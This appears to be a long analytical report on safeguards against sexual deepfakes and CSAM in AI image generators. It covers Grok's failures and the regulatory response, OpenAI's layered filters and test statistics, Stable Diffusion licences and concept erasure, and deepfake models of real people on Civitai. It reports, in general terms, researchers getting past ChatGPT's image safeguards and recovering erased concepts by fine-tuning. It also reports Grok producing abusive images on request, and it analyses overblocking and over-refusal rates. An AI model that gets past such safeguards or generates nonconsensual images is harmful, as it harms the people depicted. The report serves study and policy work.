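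In June, Wired magazine looked at hundreds of public links to material made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without consent, according to Social Media Today. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links Wired had found. Because people choose which links to publish, these findings can't be used to calculate how often Grok's safeguards fail, but they do show that xAI had not found the material on its own servers before journalists did.

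In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*. The same month, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued, alleging that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images", according to Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. His denial covers only nude images and only his own knowledge, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier counts, which included children in swimwear.

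### Design and filtering

The number of abusive images a service produces is the number of requests for them multiplied by the share that gets through. Filters reduce that share, but the product's design largely determines how many people ask. If users had made three million requests for sexualised images and a filter had stopped 99 in every 100, Grok would still have posted 30,000 images.

Several design choices increased the number of requests. Grok posted its replies publicly, so each picture advertised the feature to other users. Users could edit photos that other people had posted with one click, so someone who wanted to humiliate another person no longer had to find a separate tool or save the photo. The feature was also free until 8 January. Conger and colleagues quote the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate as saying that earlier nudifying tools had never had this distribution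 or ease of use.

Because Spicy Mode allowed adult content, xAI could not simply block all nudity. Its filters had to tell real people from fictional ones and try to judge consent. Grok's public account on X, where most of the counted images appeared, produced less explicit images than the website did, so Spicy Mode probably explains more of the images made on the website than of those on X.

Grok's filters also failed. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked, without any need to trick the system. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless. Other users then asked for sexual versions in the comments, and Grok produced those too. A basic check of each request's wording, combined with an estimate of the age of the person pictured, should have stopped many of these images.

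The later fixes look narrow. A filter that blocks bikini pictures of women but lets Grok undress a man was apparently built around the complaints X had received. A general rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photo would have covered both cases.

According to its risk reports, X also matched uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images and of intimate pictures that victims had registered with a service called StopNCII. This helps stop existing pictures from spreading, but it can't catch a picture Grok has just made, because that picture's fingerprint isn't on any list.

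Staffing may have played a part. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, who compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. But even a small team can switch off a feature. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were missing because xAI put speed, edginess and market value first. The record engagement is consistent with that view, but there is little public evidence of xAI's motives.

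In July xAI also sued a user. Suing individuals may stop some persistent offenders, but it doesn't change the design that had made abuse so easy.

### What the authorities did

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest. AI Forensics dates their blocks on Grok to 12 January, two days before X's wider restriction. Both blocks were temporary, and Indonesia had lifted its block by the time Engadget wrote about the tests on men. The blocks may have helped persuade X to act, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other governments pressing the company that week.

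In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. As of early December no outcome is publicly known.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Digital Policy Alert records that in February Ofcom also announced an audit of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

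The Act covers much less of what happens on Grok's own website and app. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it regulates search services, publishers of pornography and services where users share content with one another. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person, without searching the web, generally falls outside the Act unless other users can see it or it is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the service's duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where X's January restrictions had not applied.

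The British investigation is still open after eleven months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says that in October the regulator narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom has not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before a final decision, and plans another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

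The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation on 3 February. It covers xAI as well as X, and examines whether the companies used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Data protection law avoids the gap in the Online Safety Act, because a photo of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the model processes it. No result is publicly known here either.

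In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that this took the matter away from national regulators. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the Grok case as undecided.

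The three risk reports X had filed may become important evidence. According to Vergnolle, none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". If the Commission decides that Grok was part of X's service, X will find it hard to argue that it had properly assessed the risk.

Commentators disagree on whether the case can extend to Grok's website and apps. AI Forensics wrote in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover them, so X could restrict the public Grok account while the same capability stayed available elsewhere. Vergnolle argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed them all. She also doubts that Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools when it could have enforced existing law. Her objection to the ban is strongest for pictures posted on X. For those made privately on Grok's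 website, it depends on the Commission accepting her broader reading of the Act, whereas the new ban applies to the AI system itself.

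## OpenAI's image and video models: layered safeguards as their developer measured them

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has tested its safeguards with thousands of prompts, far more thoroughly than Reuters' reporters could. It publishes the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's risks and protections at release. In these tests, the safeguards stopped 96 to 99.5 percent of harmful requests for sexual content. In 2025 they also wrongly refused 2 to 14 percent of permitted requests. The 2026 system cards for image models omit the rate of wrongful refusals.

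### From the request to the report

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. Users could upload a photo and ask the model to alter it, which made realistic fakes of real people much easier to produce. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards, and OpenAI has kept the same basic safeguard design in its later models.

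The chat model is the first safeguard. It passes users' requests to the image tool, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse those that break the rules. A newer "thinking" mode, which reasons before it generates an image, more often turns a forbidden request into a harmless picture.

If the chat model passes the request on, filters check the prompt and any uploaded photo before the tool draws anything. By September 2026 OpenAI was also checking the photo and the prompt together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). An ordinary holiday photo and an instruction about clothing may each look harmless when checked separately, even if the combined request is abusive.

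Another filter examines the finished image before the user sees it. It combines classifiers for CSAM with a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies. The filter can catch a forbidden image even when nothing in the request indicated a violation. For video, the software scans frames, captions and audio transcripts.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to photos of real people, and the strictest to photos of children. In March 2025 it let users edit photos of adults but not realistic photos of children. A classifier sorted uploads into realistic children, realistic adults and everything else. In a test on nearly 4,000 images it recognised 97 percent of the children, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. Many of the images wrongly labelled as children presumably showed young-looking adults, since the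 classifier labelled only about 78 percent of adults correctly.

At launch, the video model Sora 2 went further by blocking videos of real people unless they were users who had opted in and registered their own likeness, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says registered users could also see and delete any video that showed them, including other users' drafts. Consent therefore came from the person in the video, whereas a nudifier's tick-box is ticked by the person making the image.

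OpenAI monitors accounts as well as filtering content. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company bans anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM, and looks for banned users who return under new accounts. If the user is on another company's product built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI tells that company about the user and gives it a chance to act, then bans the company if the problem persists.

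In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. OpenAI removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and points the user towards help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities.

OpenAI reports CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69 percent. These numbers are a poor measure of how well the image filters work, because they include reports about people who uploaded existing abuse material, and OpenAI notes that it may file several reports on the same user or image. The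 increase could come from more users, better detection or more abuse.

### What the layers catch

The best evidence on individual layers comes from OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts meant to break its rules on violence, sexual content and other subjects. An AI grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The prompt check flagged 529 of these (77.2 percent), and the image check flagged 598 (87.3 percent). Together they caught 658 (96.1 percent) and missed 27.

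If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, the share that both missed would be

0.228 × 0.127 = 0.029,

or about 20 images. The actual number was 27, so an image that got past one check may have been somewhat more likely to get past the other, although chance could explain much of the difference. Developers shouldn't assume that they can multiply the failure rates of their filters to get the failure rate of the whole system.

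In thinking mode the two checks caught a smaller share of the forbidden images, 87.5 percent, but the model also produced such images less often, in 6.7 percent of its output instead of 22 percent. Forbidden images that got past the checks therefore made up almost the same share of all generated images, 0.8 percent in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode. A developer can truthfully report the thinking-mode failure rate as 12.5 percent of forbidden images or 0.8 percent of all generated images.

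The next table gives OpenAI's results for sexual content. "Stopped" means the user would not have seen a forbidden image, either because a filter blocked it or because the model drew something harmless.

| Model and test | Harmful requests stopped | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), prompts from human testers, filters only | 97.1% | 8.8% |
| Same prompts, with refusals by the chat model | 97.9% | 11.6% |
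| GPT-4o, prompts written by software, filters only | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| Same prompts, with refusals by the chat model | 99.2% | 14.1% |
| Sora 2 (September 2025), no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sora 2, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Images 2.0, retested in September 2026 | 97.9% | Not published |
| Images 2.5 Flare (September 2026) | 99.0% | Not published |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst (September 2026) | 99.5% | Not published |

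The apparent improvement across the last three rows probably depends on a handful of images. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sexual prompts in that test, but the percentages fit a set of 193, with four failures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst. With one failure in 193 prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant.

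In the right-hand column, OpenAI counts a refusal as wrong only if its own policy allowed the request. The policy forbids most erotic images, many of which are legal, so refusing them counts as correct. The share of *lawful* requests that OpenAI refuses must therefore be higher than the table suggests.

None of these cards gives a success rate for preventing CSAM specifically, presumably because the United States bans such tests. OpenAI can test its classifiers on existing abuse images with the National Center's help, but those tests don't show how often a determined user could get the generator to produce new ones.

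### How OpenAI chose its prompts

For the March 2025 model, OpenAI used three sets of prompts. Outside testers tried to get past the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Software wrote a second set based on the company's policies, and a third set imitated real-world use. Across all kinds of content, with every layer switched on, the results were quite different:

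| Prompts | Harmful requests stopped | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Written by software | 97.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic use | 93.2% | 0.7% |

The testers' permitted requests were probably close to what the policy forbids, where mistakes are most likely. Ordinary users mostly make requests that are clearly allowed, so the safeguards wrongly block them far less often.

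The first column is more surprising because the safeguards did worse against realistic requests than against people paid to defeat them. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the result at least means that a good score against expert testers doesn't guarantee a better one in everyday use.

For Sora 2, OpenAI ran testers' prompts through a version of the model that complied with every request, then measured whether the filters caught the resulting videos. The tests leave out abusive requests that the system would have blocked before making a video, so they may understate the protection in ordinary use. They also leave out account bans, which stop some people from trying again.

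Other features of the tests make the safeguards look better than they are. The prompts are fixed, so the tests don't account for users who change their wording and retry. The grader is also an AI model, and if it misses the same harmful image as the filter, the test records that image as safe.

In 2026, the British security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images by slightly changing a widely known prompt, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC reported the problem, but the researchers said they then found other ways to get past them. Mindgard's demonstration doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that a model can score well on a fixed set of test prompts and still fail on others.

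Comparing developers is harder still. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes similar measures for its video models, including tests "to the extent legally permissible", but each company writes its own rules and prompts. Even OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.0 differ. In April 2026, about 0.9 percent of the model's test images were forbidden but not blocked. In September the figure was 1.64 percent, presumably because OpenAI had changed the test.

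### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its safeguards miss 2 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly refuse 3 percent of the others. The service produces 20 abusive images and refuses 29,970 lawful requests.

Filters typically give each request or image a score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent requests. If a lower threshold halves the missed abuse to 1 percent and doubles the wrongful refusals to 6 percent, 10 abusive images get through and 59,940 lawful requests are refused. For each additional abusive image stopped, the filter refuses 2,997 more lawful requests.

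In general, if *a* is the share of requests that are abusive, Δ*m* the fall in the share of abuse missed and Δ*f* the rise in the share of lawful requests refused, the cost of stopping one more abusive image is

((1 − *a*) / *a*) × (Δ*f* / Δ*m*).

The first factor is 999 in the example because abuse is rare. If half of all requests were abusive, it would be 1, and the same tightening would block only three lawful requests for each abusive image it stopped. Requests to Grok's public account in early January were much closer to that mix, although not every sexualised image was abusive, so overblocking would have been a weak reason to leave its filters loose.

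In OpenAI's 2025 figures for realistic use, adding refusals by the chat model reduced the share of harmful images missed from 7.1 to 6.8 percent and raised the share of permitted requests refused from 0.4 to 0.7 percent. With the same million requests, the extra layer would have stopped 3 more harmful images and refused 2,997 more permitted requests, or about 1,000 for each harmful image stopped. The changes are small enough that another set of prompts could easily give a different ratio.

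The example also shows why a company shouldn't ban everyone whose request it refuses. At the original threshold, the service refuses 30,950 requests, and only 980 of them, or about 3 percent, are abusive. The company needs stronger evidence than a refusal before it closes an account or contacts the police. OpenAI uses human reviewers for some of these decisions, after a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

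A better filter can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, or reduce both. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier, which it estimated would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same amount of abuse. If the filter in the example also flagged 48 percent fewer requests while still stopping 980 abusive ones, wrongful refusals would fall from 29,970 to about 15,100.

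But an average can hide large differences between victims. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the new classifier detected about 61 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier protects Black children considerably less than other children.

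### Self-chosen tests and overblocking

OpenAI decides what counts as harmful, selects the prompts and runs the grader, so critics have good reason to want independent tests. But Rodriguez and colleagues welcome that it published detailed results for the classifier. They argue that companies often keep such figures private for fear of criticism or liability, and that outsiders know about the racial gap only because OpenAI disclosed it. Other makers of these classifiers don't publish comparable cards, so their classifiers may be better or worse than OpenAI's.

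Publication doesn't fix a policy that is too narrow. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the Guardian found chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI would often remove a hijab from a simulated portrait, although they refused some requests to remove a dress. Many women would regard such a picture of themselves as a serious violation. If the developer's policy allows such pictures, a test based on that policy will not count them as failures.

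Other critics worry that the filters block legitimate images. Life-drawing teachers, surgeons and sex educators may all need pictures of naked bodies. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's guidelines make exceptions for some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts. But a filter often has to judge the context from a short prompt alone. Someone who works with these subjects every day could face a refusal rate far above the 0.7 percent in OpenAI's realistic test, and closer to the 12 or 14 percent in its tests on erotic content.

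Overblocking can also make customers leave. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that users complained that Google's Gemini app began refusing harmless creative writing after an update in August 2026, and that its rating in Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86. People who complain are not a representative sample, and the rating may have fallen for other reasons. Still, companies watch app ratings, and they have no comparable daily measure of the abuse they prevented.

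The usual defense of overblocking is that a wrongly refused user can rephrase the request or find another tool, while the person in a fake nude can't undo the harm. This is convincing for photos of real people, because a rule against undressing them blocks very little that anyone legitimately needs, but it is much less convincing for anatomical drawings of nobody in particular. Setting a strict threshold for the photos and a looser one for the drawings would avoid much of the overblocking without exposing real people to more abuse.

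### When a developer permits adult content

A developer that permits sexual images must distinguish real people from invented ones and judge consent, the same problem xAI had with Spicy Mode. Its filters must also distinguish adults from minors.

OpenAI's 2025 upload classifier failed to recognise 3 percent of realistic children. Such mistakes become more dangerous if the service stops banning all sexual content, because a general nudity filter would no longer be there to stop an abusive image of a child whom the classifier has mistaken for an adult. Only the filters aimed specifically at child abuse would remain.

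Some of those filters would also become weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some systems look for CSAM by combining a nudity detector with an age estimate. On a service full of lawful nudity, the nudity detector no longer separates permitted images from suspicious ones, so detection depends almost entirely on the age estimate. Classifiers trained on real abuse images can pick up other signs and may work even when the child's face isn't visible.

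According to InternetUA, OpenAI had planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations and lift the related content limits, but postponed it in early spring 2026 after a meeting of its expert council.

A developer that wants to offer adult images could limit them to invented characters and refuse uploads of real people. It would still have to check that the characters looked like adults and didn't closely resemble anyone real. Or it could use an opt-in like Sora's and require the person shown to register and approve each image. That would be much better evidence of consent than a tick-box, but the developer would have to verify the person's age and couldn't easily tell whether a partner had pressured them into agreeing.

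## Stable Diffusion: safeguards after the weights are public

OpenAI can tighten its filters at any time because every request passes through its servers. The British company Stability AI and its research partners gave up that control in August 2022, when they published the weights of their image model, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the model as a single file of a few gigabytes, which anyone could download.

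Stable Diffusion came with a licence that listed forbidden uses. Stability AI also supplied a classifier to remove unwanted pictures, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Researchers have since tried to build protection into the weights themselves. Users have made thousands of altered versions of the model, many of them meant to depict real people.

### What the licence forbids

The licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lets people use, change and share the model for free, subject to eleven restrictions. They may not use it to break the law, exploit or harm minors, harass or defame people, or spread false information to hurt someone. Some other restrictions, such as those on medical advice and on predicting who will commit a crime, have little to do with sexual images.

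The list of restrictions does not mention intimate images or consent. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) interpret the restrictions on harassment, harmful falsehoods and exploiting vulnerable groups as a ban on non-consensual intimate imagery. This interpretation is convincing when someone posts a fake nude to humiliate a colleague. It is less clear that the restrictions cover a fake nude that its maker keeps private in a place where making it is legal.

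Anyone who shares the model or an altered version, or offers either through a website, must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their agreement with users and require those users to comply. If an artist alters Stable Diffusion and a website runs the altered version, the restrictions should bind the artist, the website and its customers.

It is unclear who could enforce the licence's restrictions. The licence defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, which can include people who distribute the model. The copyright notice names two of the model's researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, "and contributors". *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a lawyer's commentary, points out that the restrictions must be enforceable at each step, but that the text doesn't specify who can enforce them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*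 (2024) cites an argument that the original developer can't sue people who got the model from someone else, and that whoever passed it on doesn't have to sue them. If so, it would be up to a nudifier to enforce the restrictions against its own customers.

In the licence, the developer also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a downloaded copy works without any contact with the developer. The copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so the developer can't later impose stricter rules on people who took the model under this licence.

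### Why nobody has sued

No developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for breaking an open image model's licence. In December 2024 Henderson and Lemley found that no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, although Stable Diffusion offered an ideal test case. xAI has since sued a Grok user, but Grok is a hosted model.

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that had used open models to make intimate images. The suit relied on California's business law, so it didn't depend on the models' licence or on the developer's willingness to sue.

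Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' inaction, because some developers are among the world's largest companies and some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free. They see a bigger problem in the licences' legal basis. A copyright licence permits copying that the owner could otherwise prevent. Copyright protects human creative work, while weights are numbers that a computer calculates during training. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission to copy them, and the conditions attached to that permission become much harder to enforce.

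A developer could still argue that the licence is a contract, but someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying allowed by copyright law. Courts have not yet settled either issue for model weights.

The developer would also have to find out about the breach. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, write that existing software can detect that a project uses a particular model but is much worse at showing what the project uses it for. They support such licences and want better ways to trace pictures back to models, because otherwise people may stop taking the licences seriously.

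Henderson and Lemley see some advantages in weak enforcement, because developers also use these terms to hold back competitors, and the terms can discourage honest research. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid. This seems right for fake nudes, because a criminal law applies to everyone, including people who never accepted a licence. The police still have to find the offender, which is hard when everything was done on a home computer.

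### Stricter rules, and models with none

Stability AI's later licences are more specific. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), a revision from November 2022, kept the aim of combining openness with responsible use. In December 2023 Stability AI (2023) tied a new research licence to a separate use policy that the company can change "from time to time". New rules can therefore apply, at least on paper, to people who already have a model under that licence.

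Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, bans non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM. It also bans all other content relating to sexual acts, including lawful pornography, and it applies to people who run the weights on their own machines. If Stability AI learns of a violation, it may cut off the user's access to its products and services. That would seriously harm a business that depends on those services, but it would have little effect on someone who already has a copy of the weights.

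Many other developers put no limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, in January 2026. Of these, 61.4 percent had permissive licences, and only 21.2 percent came with a use policy. The sample includes language models, so the shares for image models alone may differ.

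The most common licence was Apache 2.0, which was written for ordinary code. It gives everyone broad rights whatever the use, and Chae and colleagues argue that this makes it incompatible with a separate use policy. Alibaba has published such a policy for Qwen, the model family that at least two leading nudifiers appear to use. But most of the Qwen models in the sample had Apache licences, and their documentation didn't mention the policy, so a developer that wanted to sue would have a weak case.

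### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure, the main form of safety fine-tuning for open image models, changes the weights so that the model no longer produces something, such as nudity. Stability AI had earlier trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The paper's method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only 1,000 short training steps and no new pictures.

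The method uses what the model already knows about the concept. A diffusion model can predict the noise in a picture with or without a prompt, and the difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. Image software normally exaggerates this difference to make the picture match the prompt more closely. Gandikota and colleagues trained a copy of the model to do the opposite for the unwanted concept:

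ε′(*x*, *c*, *t*) ← ε(*x*, *t*) − η[ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε(*x*, *t*)]

*x* is the partly noisy picture, *t* is the step in the denoising process and *c* is the text that names the concept. ε(*x*, *t*) is the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, and ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) is its prediction with *c* as the prompt. ε′ is the prediction of the copy being trained, and the arrow means that training moves this prediction towards the value on the right. η sets how strongly training steers the copy away from the concept.

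Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture without the prompt and 0.5 with it, so naming the concept adds 0.3. If η is 1, the copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the same prompt now steers the picture away from the concept.

The researchers tested the method on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's pictures, 417 of Stable Diffusion 2.0's and 134 of the erased model's. They also varied η and checked whether software could still recognise ordinary objects in the model's pictures:

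| Strength of erasure (η) | Reduction in nude outputs | Loss of accuracy in recognising ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The first setting removes most of the nudity with a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary objects. Raising η from 1 to 10 increases the share removed by only nine percentage points and makes that loss almost five times as large.

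Many of the test prompts don't mention nudity, so the results are good evidence about users who get a nude picture by accident, but much weaker evidence about someone who is trying to make one. The same study also shows that erasure can be superficial. When the researchers erased churches, the model sometimes dropped the crosses but kept the buildings, and software still recognised a church in 54 percent of the pictures, down from 74 percent.

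Erasing a concept from a model's weights leaves no separate filter for users to remove, but the concept can still be recovered. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users can't circumvent the erasure even if they have the weights, but later evaluations recovered erased concepts from models treated with this and similar methods. Further training can also bring a concept back, even when the training pictures are harmless. *TILDE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, cites an evaluation called *The Illusion of Unlearning*.

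Since 2025, researchers have tried to make erasure survive further training. Some methods simulate the fine-tuning a user might do later and adjust the weights so that less of the concept returns. Others link the erased concept to harmless ones, so that relearning it damages the rest of the model. In their developers' tests, these methods withstand fine-tuning better than older ones. They make misuse harder but don't rule it out. Henderson and Lemley cite earlier work concluding that someone with unlimited resources and full access to a model can always break its safeguards.

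Side effects limit erasure too. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* reports that removing nudity considerably changes how a model draws related subjects, such as women. Its proposed method identifies the subjects most affected and protects them during training. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that such links between concepts limit what unlearning can achieve. A model needs a good deal of information about bodies to draw clothed people well, so it is hard to see how erasure could remove all information about nudity without making those pictures worse.

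### Altered models of real people

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to draw a particular person. Most people who do this now publish a small add-on file of extra weights, which leaves the original model unchanged. Others can download the file and use it with their own copy of the model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted such variants on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. They collected every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which generated realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

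The researchers then took a second sample from both Civitai and Hugging Face. It covered variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. They left out variants that few people had downloaded and judged the rest by hand from their names and descriptions.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
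| Meant to depict identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those that depicted women | 95% | 97% |
| Name indicated sexual content | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |

Across both families, 96 percent of the variants of identifiable people depicted women. None of the Hugging Face descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

For ethical reasons the researchers didn't run any of the models, so they don't know how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. A single download could lead to thousands of images or to none. Creators had tagged about 5,000 of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 77 "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags.

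That ban covered the pictures displayed on the site but didn't clearly cover a model that could make such pictures, as long as its sample images were innocent. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against any content published without the consent of the people shown, but the second sample still included almost 200 deepfake variants hosted there.

Civitai enforced its rules on depicting children much better. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the researchers found no model on the site designed for realistic pictures of minors. Screening by a host can work, at least for models whose purpose is recognisable.

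Banning the busiest uploaders would also have helped. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Nearly half of the accounts had uploaded only one each, so a host would still have needed to check new models from everyone else.

### When the card payments stopped

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 after pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*, it first banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, made content showing real people harder to find, and stopped people from earning money with it.

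Civitai still lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Customers could no longer buy memberships or the site's internal currency by card. That month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people, citing its payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second sharing site then restricted pornographic and celebrity models, which it called a temporary measure.

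The pressure worked because the sites needed the money, but uploaders had much less at stake. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips. Some creators also took paid commissions, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most requests on Civitai were for add-on files, which the buyer can reuse. Still, many uploaders evidently worked for little or nothing, so a payment ban would give them little reason to stop.

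*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that people re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host. That is about one for every seven celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier, so the ban probably made most of them harder to find. The count doesn't include private exchanges, however. *It Takes a Forum* found that people on one anonymous forum shared more models and related files in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban. The paper suggests that the ban may have driven people there, but given the delay, there could be other causes.

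Payment companies also have no particular reason to distinguish abusive pictures from lawful ones. The second site's restrictions covered all pornography, including pictures of invented adults. Attorneys general from 47 US states have since written to payment companies about AI-made intimate images. A legislature could give those companies a narrower rule, aimed at AI models of real people, and let the people affected appeal. Without such a rule, the companies will probably cut off whatever they consider a risk to their business.

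### Should developers publish the weights?

Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that open releases let developers freely adapt a model and build new applications with it. Most of the altered models seem to serve purposes other than abusive sexual imagery. In the sample from Hawkins and colleagues, about 90 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 69 percent of the Flux variants had neither a name that suggested sexual content nor any sign of being meant to depict a real person. Some of these models may still be abusive, since creators sometimes hide what a model is for.

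Open weights also help small companies compete, because a company that runs its own model doesn't have to accept another developer's prices or fear losing access. Stability AI revised the licence for Stable Diffusion 3 so that only businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue have to pay, according to Digital Trends' *Stable Diffusion just got better and cheaper*. Artists who work with nudes can also use a local model to avoid the overblocking that hosted services impose.

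The best argument for making weights public is probably that it lets outside researchers test safeguards. Gandikota and colleagues could test erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion because they had its weights, and other researchers could then show where erasure fails. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine its image models in the same way.

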